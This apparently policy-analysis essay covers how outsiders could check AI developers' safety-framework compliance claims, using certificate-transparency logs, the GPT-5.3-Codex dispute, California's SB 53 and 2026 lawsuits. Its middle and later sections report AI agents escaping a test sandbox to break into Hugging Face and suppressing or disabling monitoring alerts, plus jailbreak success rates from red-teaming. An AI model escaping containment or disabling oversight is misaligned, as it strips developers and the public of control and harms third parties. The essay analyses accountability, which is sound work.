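Readers can't use a changelog to check a developer unless the earlier versions are still available. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its main safety framework, has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't verify the changes it reports.

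Version numbers don't fully solve the problem either, because on nine occasions developers replaced a framework file without changing its version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but two were material, both in Meta's version 1.1. One narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most advanced existing models to only those that exceed them. Two people could therefore quote "Meta's framework, version 1.1" accurately and disagree about whether it covered a given model.

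Outsiders currently do much of the monitoring for such edits. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs changes to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. According to Zhu, the Watchtower documents unannounced changes but doesn't measure how common they are. Zhu's own collection draws on fourteen files from the Internet Archive and lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each so that anyone can detect later alterations.

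These archives have preserved texts that developers replaced, but they depend on volunteers and donors who happened to save the right page at the right time. A developer can also dispute an archived copy by questioning whether the archivist altered it. The people who run the web's security solved much of a similar problem with a log whose keeper doesn't have to be trusted.

### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

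When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the web address to an encryption key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files. If an authority gives a criminal a certificate for the bank's address, the criminal can pose as the bank, and the bank may never find out.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specifies public, append-only logs of certificates, which the bank or anyone else can search for certificates that shouldn't exist. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) replaced that specification and kept its purpose, but the small worked example in the 2013 text still explains the method well.

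The logs rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, in this case 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The log combines the fingerprints of its entries into a hash tree:

> hash of an entry = H(0 ‖ entry)
>
> hash of a pair = H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

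Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The 0 and 1 are marker bytes that stop anyone from passing off a pair as an entry. The log pairs up the entries' hashes and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The log signs the root at regular intervals, and anyone can save a copy.

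An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the log without anyone downloading the whole log. The 2013 example has seven entries, numbered 0 to 6. To prove that it contains entry 3, the log supplies three hashes: one for entry 2, one for entries 0 and 1 together, and one for entries 4 to 6 together. The checker hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 2, then with the hash of entries 0 and 1, which gives the hash of the first four entries. Combining that with the hash of entries 4 to 6 gives a root hash. If it matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log.

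Proving that one entry belongs to a log takes roughly one hash for each level of the log's tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that the proof therefore needs about log₂ N hashes for a log of N entries. For a log of about a million entries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), that is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

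A **consistency proof** shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose someone saved the root when the log held three entries, and it now holds seven. The log supplies the hashes of entry 2, entry 3, entries 0 and 1 together, and entries 4 to 6 together. The hash of entries 0 and 1, combined with the hash of entry 2, must reproduce the saved root. All four hashes combined must produce the new root. If the log had altered entry 1 in the meantime, it couldn't supply a hash for entries 0 and 1 that fits both roots. For a million entries, the proof takes at most 21 hashes.

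A dishonest log operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different groups of people. Comparing the roots each group received would reveal this, but someone has to do it.

Hash trees can't show that a log is complete, because an authority might simply not submit a bad certificate. The specification therefore requires browsers to reject any certificate that lacks a log's signed timestamp. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but browsers that follow the rule will refuse it, so it is of little use to a criminal. The timestamp also provides a date that the authority can't choose. The log accepts only certificates with a chain of signatures leading back to a known authority, so the authority can't easily disown what it issued.

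### Disputes over website certificates

A dispute starts when someone finds a bad certificate, and in 2013 Laurie and colleagues deliberately left the next steps to others. Browser makers decide which certificate authorities their browsers trust, and they require each authority to publish the policy it follows when issuing certificates and to report publicly when it breaks the rules.

According to the *CA/Incident Dashboard* of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, anyone may open a compliance case against a certificate authority in a public tracker. The authority's response must include an incident report, and failing to respond properly is itself a reportable breach. Netlock, a Hungarian authority, has separate cases for missing a 72-hour deadline to answer a third party's report and for publishing a full incident report more than 14 days after notification.

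Some of these cases closely resemble a dispute over an AI safety framework. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, reported in *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026) that it had missed a June deadline to state in its published policy that it complies with the current rules of Google's Chrome browser. HARICA's *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS* (2026) concerns certificates that conflicted with that authority's published policy. An AI developer that broke its framework in a minor way would have no comparable public place to report it.

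Mistakes in the record are common even here. Ben Wilson (2026), who manages Mozilla's certificate programme, reviewed 141 incident reports from January and February 2026 with the help of AI. The largest group of root causes, for which he gives no count, involved wrong, missing or late compliance information, such as web addresses in a register that didn't match those in the certificates. Outsiders can spot such mismatches because both the register and the certificates are public.

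Under version 1.6 of its policy, the Chrome Root Program could, after weighing the wider context, respond to a breach by removing a certificate authority or limiting which of its certificates Chrome accepts. Such rulings aren't new. DigiCert's *The Entrust Distrust* mentions that Symantec lost browsers' trust in 2018.

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust's certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) lists the reasons as six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve, and no measurable progress in response to public incident reports. Mozilla had documented Entrust's problems several weeks earlier, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome is dropping support for a key privacy system*. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* (2024) quotes a statement that Entrust had a clear opportunity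 to address the failures in a first report, fell short, and then got another chance. Sectigo, a competitor, complains in *Google to distrust Entrust certificates* that Entrust was extremely slow to revoke faulty certificates.

Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates by default from 12 November 2024 but continued to trust older ones. The decision therefore rested largely on a pattern in public documents, many of them Entrust's own, and no single incident had to be serious enough to justify it.

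Google used almost the same reasons in May 2025 against Netlock and Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom. According to Google's post on that case, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Chrome would by default stop trusting any of their certificates whose earliest log timestamp came after 31 July 2025, so neither company could avoid the cut-off by backdating a certificate. Focus Taiwan's *Google Chrome to distrust newer Chunghwa Telecom digital certificates* (2025) reports Chunghwa's reply that the decision had nothing to do with any cybersecurity issue. Even if that is true, the decision could still be right, because Google was judging whether the companies had followed the rules and kept their promises and didn't need to show that anyone had been harmed.

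In a 2026 case, a respondent used public records in its own defence. Chrome requires certificate authorities to separate the certificates that identify websites from those for other purposes. On 10 July, Chrome notified Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority, that six of its intermediate certificates broke this rule. Firmaprofesional had twice confirmed that it had read the policy and intended to comply. Its *Chrome Root Progam Policy* (2026) records that it found a seventh offending certificate and corrected Chrome's description of two others, which Chrome accepted. Firmaprofesional also agreed to a cut-off of 30 September.

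Firmaprofesional later announced that it had stopped issuing website certificates from the old system. Outsiders couldn't have checked this from the announcement alone, but the authority could point to a public search of certificate records, in which its latest certificate was valid from 6 August. It might have issued another certificate in secret, but browsers that require a log timestamp would reject that certificate.

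These cases are better evidence for the value of public records than for the power of outside challengers. Chrome raised the breach in the Firmaprofesional case, and in August 2026 it told the Japanese certificate authority SECOM (2026) that SECOM had broken a notification rule and asked it to file a public report. That made Google both the complainant and the judge. Removal from Chrome also isn't always a penalty. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* describes three DigiCert entries due to be removed from Chrome in July 2026 only because of the rule on separate systems.

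### What AI developers could borrow

The simplest practice to copy is how versions are handled. A developer could sign each version of its framework and each system card, and record its hash in an append-only log on the day of publication. If the developer later replaced the file under the same label, as Meta did with version 1.1, anyone with the new file would find that its hash didn't match the one in the log. The old text can't be recovered from the hash, so someone other than the developer must also keep full copies.

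The log hardly requires advanced technology. Hash trees are valuable for certificates because there are so many certificates, whereas Zhu found only 43 framework files from twelve developers. A regulator could keep a plain list of hashes and dates, and a university and a couple of nonprofits could keep copies of it. Getting every developer to submit every version would be much harder than building the log.

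Publishing incident reports would be a bigger change. The reports that California and the EU require aren't public, so outsiders can't see a pattern of incidents like the one that counted against Entrust. A public log could at least list each incident's date, the framework commitment at stake and the repair the developer promised. If some details were too dangerous to publish, the developer could log a hash of the confidential report. Anyone could then use the hash to check that the report hadn't been altered if it later became public.

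The completeness of certificate logs is much harder to copy. Browsers can refuse an unlogged certificate automatically, but nothing comparable stops customers from using an AI model whose system card isn't in a log. A law could forbid release without a logged card, or large cloud providers could refuse to host such models. Either measure would cover public releases fairly well, but wouldn't reveal an incident that a developer kept to itself or a model that it used only internally.

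Even a complete log proves only what a developer said and when, not that it was true. A certificate log contains the certificates in dispute, whereas a system card only describes tests that happened elsewhere. If a developer enters a card with an invented test result, the log will record and date it like any other. The log can stop the developer from later denying the statement or quietly correcting it, which helps a challenger who finds contrary evidence, but that evidence has to come from another source.

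In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics can meet this standard for OpenAI's framework, because Zhu's collection contains version 2 from April 2025 and a replacement file from that June with no material changes. The collection doesn't include system cards, so a challenger should also produce a dated copy of the GPT-5.3-Codex card from an independent archive. If OpenAI has edited the card since the release, the challenger should quote both texts and specify which one they dispute.

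## Disputes brought so far against AI developers

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is probably the closest anyone has come to challenging a developer's compliance claim from public documents. It is about one row of a table in OpenAI's safety framework and one note in a system card. Careful readers of both disagree about whether OpenAI broke its promise.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High and a Critical level for each of three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High cyber ability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A table lists the risk OpenAI sees at each level and the safeguards it requires.

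For High cyber ability, the risk column describes two dangers. People could use the model to carry out far more attacks than they can now. The model could also get around the monitoring and the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that OpenAI uses to control it, which would make every other risk harder for OpenAI to control. The second danger arises only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

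The safeguards column requires protection against misuse when outside customers get the model. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. This requirement doesn't mention autonomy.

The misalignment promise therefore concerns OpenAI's own use of the model. The relevant date is when that use became large-scale, which could be well before the public release. The system card doesn't give that date.

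At least one outsider who summarised version 2 of the framework read it much as OpenAI's critics do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that High cyber ability triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but qualifies this with "probably".

### The rating and the note

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company launched that it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one test, a set of simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

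OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. The difference hardly affects the dispute, because OpenAI wrote in the system card that treating the model as High activated the associated safeguards.

OpenAI described its safeguards against misuse at length. It had trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests, set up automated monitoring of conversations and tracked risky accounts. Customers who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, describes the same approach.

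OpenAI had less to report on misalignment. It had monitored internal use of its Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring didn't prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal deployment would require.

In a note at the end of the passage, OpenAI explained that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. The framework could be read as requiring these safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber ability. OpenAI had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

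### The complaint and the answers

Five days after the model's release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, the nonprofit that runs the AI Policy Watchtower, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI had rated the model High but didn't appear to have put the required misalignment safeguards in place.

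In answer to OpenAI's note, Midas also argued that even if the autonomy condition applied, OpenAI couldn't prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Midas added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The spokesperson added that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, which are tests used in place of a direct measurement, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Those experts included the Safety Advisory Group, the OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework.

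Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it.

Nolan also asked the office of California's attorney general, which enforces SB 53. The office said it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. By mid-November 2026, no ruling on the complaint seems to have become public. An outsider can't tell whether the state rejected the complaint, shelved it or is still working on it.

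### What the documents settled

A challenger could prove much of Midas's case with a few quotations. They would show that OpenAI treated the model as High and used it internally, that the safeguards column contains no autonomy condition, and that OpenAI wrote that its internal monitoring fell short of what a safeguards report would need.

The promise's meaning is unclear from the documents, although Midas's reading is plainer. OpenAI put a condition in the risk column but left it out of the safeguards column, where a reader would look for what OpenAI has to do.

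The table's layout gives OpenAI's reading some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the same row. The only risk in the cyber row that misalignment safeguards would obviously address is the one that depends on autonomy.

In another table in the framework, the row on long-range autonomy requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any of the three categories. Taken alone, that would cover every High model, including GPT-5.3-Codex. But the column heading is "Potential response", and OpenAI could argue that a requirement in the autonomy row applies only to models with such autonomy.

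Outsiders also can't check what OpenAI intended when it wrote the framework in April 2025. An internal memo from that time might show its intent, but a note published on release day can't, because a company that had overlooked the requirement could have written the same note.

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it still has to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The system card contains evidence on both sides:

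- **For autonomy:** OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre also found the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours.
- **Against autonomy:** The simulated networks were easier than real, well-defended targets. In a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, which the security firm Irregular ran, the model solved nothing.

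Outsiders could run their own autonomy tests on the released model, but no result would be decisive. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, its claim had no decision rule. If OpenAI had written the autonomy condition into the safeguards column and named a test and a score, most of this dispute would have been about whether the model reached that score.

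Even if OpenAI broke its framework, SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might still protect its statements about complying. Ambiguous wording would therefore probably help OpenAI more in defending those statements than in defending its conduct.

The system card could also support a different complaint, about safeguards against misuse. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests. In a separate 1,375-hour campaign, red teamers found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they had.

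OpenAI still judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", partly because it expected to detect users who got past its safeguards. An outsider may doubt this judgment but can't prove it false, because the framework sets no number for "sufficiently". Midas had a stronger basis for its challenge because it could point to a specific safeguard that the framework required and that OpenAI didn't claim in the system card to have met.

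### Where an outsider can complain in California

Anyone can send the California attorney general evidence that a developer has broken its framework. The attorney general enforces SB 53's civil penalties and can investigate and go to court, which makes the office the most powerful recipient an outsider could choose. But as the February complaint showed, the office may not say whether it is investigating.

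SB 53 also gives the public a way to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the section that Counsel Stack reproduces, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, which outsiders will rarely know.

This route is also a poor fit for false compliance claims, because breaking a promise does not count as an incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED reports that the law did not require OpenAI to disclose even the July 2026 episode in which its models escaped a test and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. The law excludes the kind of safety evaluation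 OpenAI was running.

Outsiders can't easily find out what happens to these confidential reports either. CalMatters (2025) reported that even legislators and the governor may receive them with trade secrets blacked out. The first annual overview is not due until January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so it is too early to judge whether reports from the public have any effect.

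The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences, if any, incident reports will have. It also notes that the law doesn't protect outside evaluation firms from retaliation if they report a problem. That matters for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because Irregular and another firm, Apollo Research, tested a near-final version of the model and may know more about its autonomy than any member of the public.

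Officials in other states can act on public records too. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in fourteen other states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. They argued that the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, based on "facts already in the public record", mostly press reports and OpenAI's own post.

Anyone who followed the news carefully could have written that part of the letter. But the attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of internal material and to stop running hacking tests of that kind until it could show they were safe. OpenAI had reason to take those demands seriously because the attorneys general could sue.

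### The lawsuits of November 2026

Plaintiffs in two lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court have since asked for far more than a ruling on one promise. On 12 November, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News.

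The nonprofits base their case on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies put people's health at risk and disrupt the use of their property, including computers. They also say they had to neglect other work to deal with the harms. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits also call the companies' practices a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the public's health or enjoyment.

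Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation. The complaint also describes incidents in which AI systems hacked companies and government websites. Meta declined to comment when the suit was filed, and the other four companies did not immediately respond.

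Statements like Amodei's are strong evidence that a company knew about a danger, but they aren't compliance claims. He didn't say that Anthropic had followed a particular rule, so nobody can disprove the statement by comparing it with a rule. To win, the nonprofits have to persuade a court that developing these models is itself unlawful, which is much harder than showing that a developer broke a written promise.

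Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued only OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the same unfair competition law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were escaping. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents.

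California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office.

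Bonta partly uses the method a challenger would use, comparing OpenAI's safety promises with its later publications, including its October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The promises were internal claims, which outsiders could hardly have refuted until OpenAI published contrary evidence.

KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence doesn't mean they had none. If developers face lawsuits mainly over what they choose to reveal, they have a reason to reveal less. A legal duty to publish incidents would weaken that reason, because silence would also carry a penalty.

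Even the attorney general says he doesn't have all the information. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, but the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the office complained OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions" about such incidents.

None of the press accounts of either suit mentions SB 53, though the complaints may cite it. If the nonprofits didn't cite it, that would be unsurprising, because only the attorney general can enforce the law's penalties. Bonta could have used it, and the accounts don't explain why he relied on older and broader laws. He may have done so because SB 53 deals largely with frameworks, reports and statements, while his central accusation is that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly. The accounts also don't connect his suit with the February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

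Both suits were days old at the time of these reports, and no court had ruled on their claims. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, is further along. It accuses the company of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November.

### How 43 earlier disputes ended

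Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied what happens when people make demands of the organisations behind an AI system. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit" and got 296 results. They added cases from the news and from two earlier studies.

After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidate cases. They kept those in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped collecting when new cases no longer added anything to their categories. That left 43 cases, including disputes over welfare algorithms, facial recognition and chatbots.

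Pi and colleagues sorted the organisations' responses into six types. The counts below are totals of the labels in their list of cases, and one case often has several labels.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the system | 20 | Boris Johnson called the UK's exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Avoid scrutiny | 16 | Idaho called its formula for Medicaid budgets a trade secret |
| Deny responsibility | 15 | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
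| Deny or play down harm | 15 | The robotaxi company Cruise first left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restrict who can challenge, or where | 9 | São Paulo argued that Brazil's data law did not cover its metro cameras |
| Concede a little, or delay | 5 or 6 | Amazon appealed a French fine and kept monitoring its workers |

In February, OpenAI answered that its critics had misread its promise. That answer doesn't fit neatly into any of these types, probably because most of the 43 disputes were about harm or whether anyone should use the system at all. None was about whether a developer had followed its own safety framework.

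The outcomes look fairly good for the challengers, with 30 of the 43 cases leading to at least some real change. The organisation abandoned the system in 16 cases, and 15 led to a change in policy or in how the organisation worked. In seven cases, people received compensation or got back what they had lost. Six cases had a purely symbolic outcome or none, and seven were still going on. These counts add up to more than 43 because many cases had more than one outcome.

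But 30 out of 43 isn't a success rate for AI disputes in general. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-profile cases, and failures that drew less attention probably left fewer records. One or both of the earlier studies they drew on covered decisions to discontinue algorithms, so abandoned systems are probably overrepresented.

The study also labels some outcomes generously. It counts the Amazon case as an institutional change even though the company carried on during its appeal. It counts a dispute over pay at McDonald's as compensated, although its own summary describes the proceedings as ongoing.

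Only a few cases involved leading AI developers. Authors who sued Anthropic for training its models on pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion. A suit against OpenAI over personal data was unresolved. A hunger strike against Anthropic and an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments each achieved at most a symbolic result. The authors who sued had a law that clearly applied and a court that could order payment, but nobody had the power to rule on the demands of the hunger strikers and letter-writers.

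Pi and colleagues found a similar contrast between the Anthropic settlement and the case of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. European regulators have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. In both cases the harm was well documented and the challengers were organised, but the cases differed in whether anyone could enforce the result.

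Disputes ended within the same year when the harm was immediate and the organisation responsible was obvious and had an easy alternative. They stalled when the harm lay in the future and the demand threatened an organisation's central interests. A dispute about a skipped safety test concerns future harm, and it also threatens the developer's central interests if the challenger wants to delay a release. The developer would give up much less by correcting a system card.

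### A dispute that outsiders could test

One of the quickest cases was about how a released product behaved. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US nonprofit, replaced its human helpline with a chatbot called Tessa. When a user complained about Tessa's advice, a vice president of the association accused the user of making it up. The association acknowledged the problem only after activists and experts confirmed that Tessa gave harmful advice, such as weight-loss tips. It suspended the chatbot in June.

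The critics could use the chatbot's answers as evidence, so they didn't need the association's internal records. Their case was also easier to make because even one weight-loss tip was indefensible on a helpline for people with eating disorders, whereas a single answer couldn't refute a claim like the 94% refusal rate.

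## Who may challenge, and what makes it worth their while

Checking a system card against a framework takes skilled people a good deal of time, and they may find nothing wrong. A challenge procedure depends on this work, so it needs a rule on who may file and has to make filing worthwhile for at least some of those eligible.

### Who should be allowed to file

Standing is the right to file a challenge. If only injured people had standing, almost nobody could dispute a compliance claim, because a false claim may not have harmed anyone.

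The alternative is to let anyone file a challenge, perhaps after paying a deposit. Some designers of blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, have done this. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) describes a system for moving bitcoin between networks in which only a small, closed group of firms can claim payments, but anyone can dispute a claim. The system might have about 20 claimants and 200 challengers, called "watchtowers", which could be individuals or nonprofits.

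The case for letting anyone challenge a compliance claim is that one good challenger may be enough. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) makes this point about systems that accept a computer's result unless someone disputes it. Most participants can be dishonest, provided that one honest challenger spots the error and objects. A rule that limits who may challenge might exclude the only person who noticed the error.

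Open standing can be hard on the respondent, though. Fifty people could file against one honest developer, some just to cause delay. Lerner and Futoransky deal with a similar danger by holding disputes in rounds. The honest party defends itself against a few challengers first, wins their deposits, and uses that money to fund a larger round. If the rounds start with one dispute and double each time, six rounds are enough for 63 challengers, and the honest party needs no more money at the start than it would for a single dispute.

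A developer's lawyers can't easily double their workload. But an adjudicator could hear all the challenges to the same sentence in a compliance claim together, and losing challengers' deposits could go towards the developer's costs.

### When filing pays

Suppose a challenger cares only about money. Preparing the case costs c. With probability p the challenger wins and receives a reward R, and otherwise the challenger loses a deposit D. The average gain from filing is:

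> pR − (1 − p)D − c

This is positive when:

> p > (c + D) ÷ (R + D)

If the reward is $200,000, the cost of filing is $30,000, and a losing challenger forfeits a $20,000 deposit, filing pays on average when the chance of winning is above 50,000 ÷ 220,000, or about 23%. Without a deposit, the threshold is 15%. A challenger with a 20% chance would gain $10,000 on average without the deposit but lose $6,000 with it. The deposit is meant to discourage weak cases like this.

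The same formula gives very different results for other challengers. All the amounts in the table are invented, and each challenger spends $30,000 preparing the case.

| Challenger | Gain from winning | Deposit | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid challenger, no deposit | $200,000 | $0 | 15% |
| Paid challenger | $200,000 | $20,000 | 23% |
| Paid challenger, large deposit | $200,000 | $140,000 | 50% |
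| Rival that would also win $2 million of business | $2,200,000 | $20,000 | 2% |
| Nonprofit that gets its costs back if it wins | $30,000 | $20,000 | 100% |
| Nonprofit that gains nothing | $0 | $20,000 | Filing never pays |

A nonprofit that gains nothing from winning would need a 250% chance of winning to break even, which is impossible. Even if it were certain to win, it would get its deposit back and still be $30,000 poorer. Refunding a winner's costs, as some pollution laws do with legal fees, would let the nonprofit break even only if it were certain to win.

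Nonprofits do bring complaints, so they value something besides money. The formula can include this if R is whatever winning is worth to them. A nonprofit with a 90% chance of winning should file if winning is worth more than about $36,000 to it, and one with an even chance should file if it is worth more than about $80,000. Donors might pay that much to expose a skipped test for biological weapons, but probably not to correct a date in a system card.

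Waiving the deposit reduces the $36,000 only to about $33,000, because a challenger who expects to win also expects to get the deposit back. The main obstacle is the cost of doing the work, so a grant paid in advance would help a nonprofit more than a waiver would.

The rival, by contrast, would file with only a 2% chance of success, and a deposit large enough to deter it would shut out every other challenger. A fairer rule would set the deposit according to the challenger's means and its commercial interest in the result.

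Some challenges will end undecided because the developer holds the missing record, and the challenger should then get the deposit back. For a challenger with a 20% chance of winning and a 40% chance of an undecided result, the refund turns an average loss of $6,000 into an average gain of $2,000.

### What the developer should put up

The reward has to come from somewhere, and one source is a deposit from the developer. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a general system of this kind on behalf of their company, Operator Labs. Whoever submits a piece of work puts up a deposit, and anyone can dispute the work during a challenge window. A verifier then rules, and other people can challenge that ruling in turn. The deposit has to satisfy this condition:

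> B > F ÷ P

A challenger who can win the developer's whole deposit, B, gains P × B on average, where P is the estimated probability that the work contains an error. Checking the work and bringing a challenge costs F, so it pays only if P × B is larger than F. If F is $30,000 and one claim in ten is false, the developer has to deposit more than $300,000. If one in a hundred is false, the deposit has to exceed $3 million.

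Shi and Joo also allow for a deposit from the challenger, who loses it when the challenge fails. The condition then becomes:

> B > (F + (1 − P)D) ÷ P

This is the filing condition rearranged, with the developer's deposit as the reward. If one claim in ten is false, requiring a $20,000 deposit from the challenger raises the developer's minimum deposit from $300,000 to $480,000. A challenger deposit that discourages weak challenges therefore also increases the amount the developer must deposit to attract good ones.

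Shi and Joo's formula leaves out what a developer gains from a false claim, so it doesn't support their conclusion that telling the truth is the only rational choice when the condition holds. If skipping a test let a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million, a $3 million deposit might attract plenty of challengers, but the developer would still come out ahead after losing it. If challengers caught half of all false claims and the developer kept its extra earnings, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million for false claims to be unprofitable on average, compared with California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

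Rewards for challengers and penalties for developers should therefore be separate amounts. A challenger needs enough to cover the work and the risk, which for comparing two documents is far less than $100 million. The penalty has to exceed what the developer gains by breaking its promise.

Shi and Joo also assume that somebody can detect and demonstrate any error at a finite cost, and they accept that this restricts their system to work that people can practically show to be wrong. The system would suit publication and consistency claims, and some behaviour claims, but not a claim that a safety committee approved a release. They report no trial of it.

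They expect better language models to push the cost of finding errors towards zero. That seems plausible for comparisons between documents. But cheaper analysis also makes bad challenges cheaper to file, and somebody still has to answer them.

### Why checkers stop checking

The better a challenge procedure works, the fewer false claims developers make. P in the formula B > F ÷ P then falls, and checking becomes less rewarding. Checkers who never find anything eventually stop looking, and developers can safely make false claims again. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma.

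Researchers have studied the incentives to challenge mainly in optimistic rollups, which are systems that make blockchains cheaper to use. An operator processes a batch of transactions away from the main blockchain and posts the result there. The system accepts the result unless someone disputes it within a set period, usually seven days. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models these incentives. The operator puts up a deposit, and a successful challenger receives half of it while the system destroys the other half. An unsuccessful challenger loses their own deposit.

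If checking costs nothing, the checker always checks and the operator stays honest. Even a small cost makes this arrangement unstable, because the checker can save money by not checking an honest operator's work, and an operator who knows that nobody is checking can steal.

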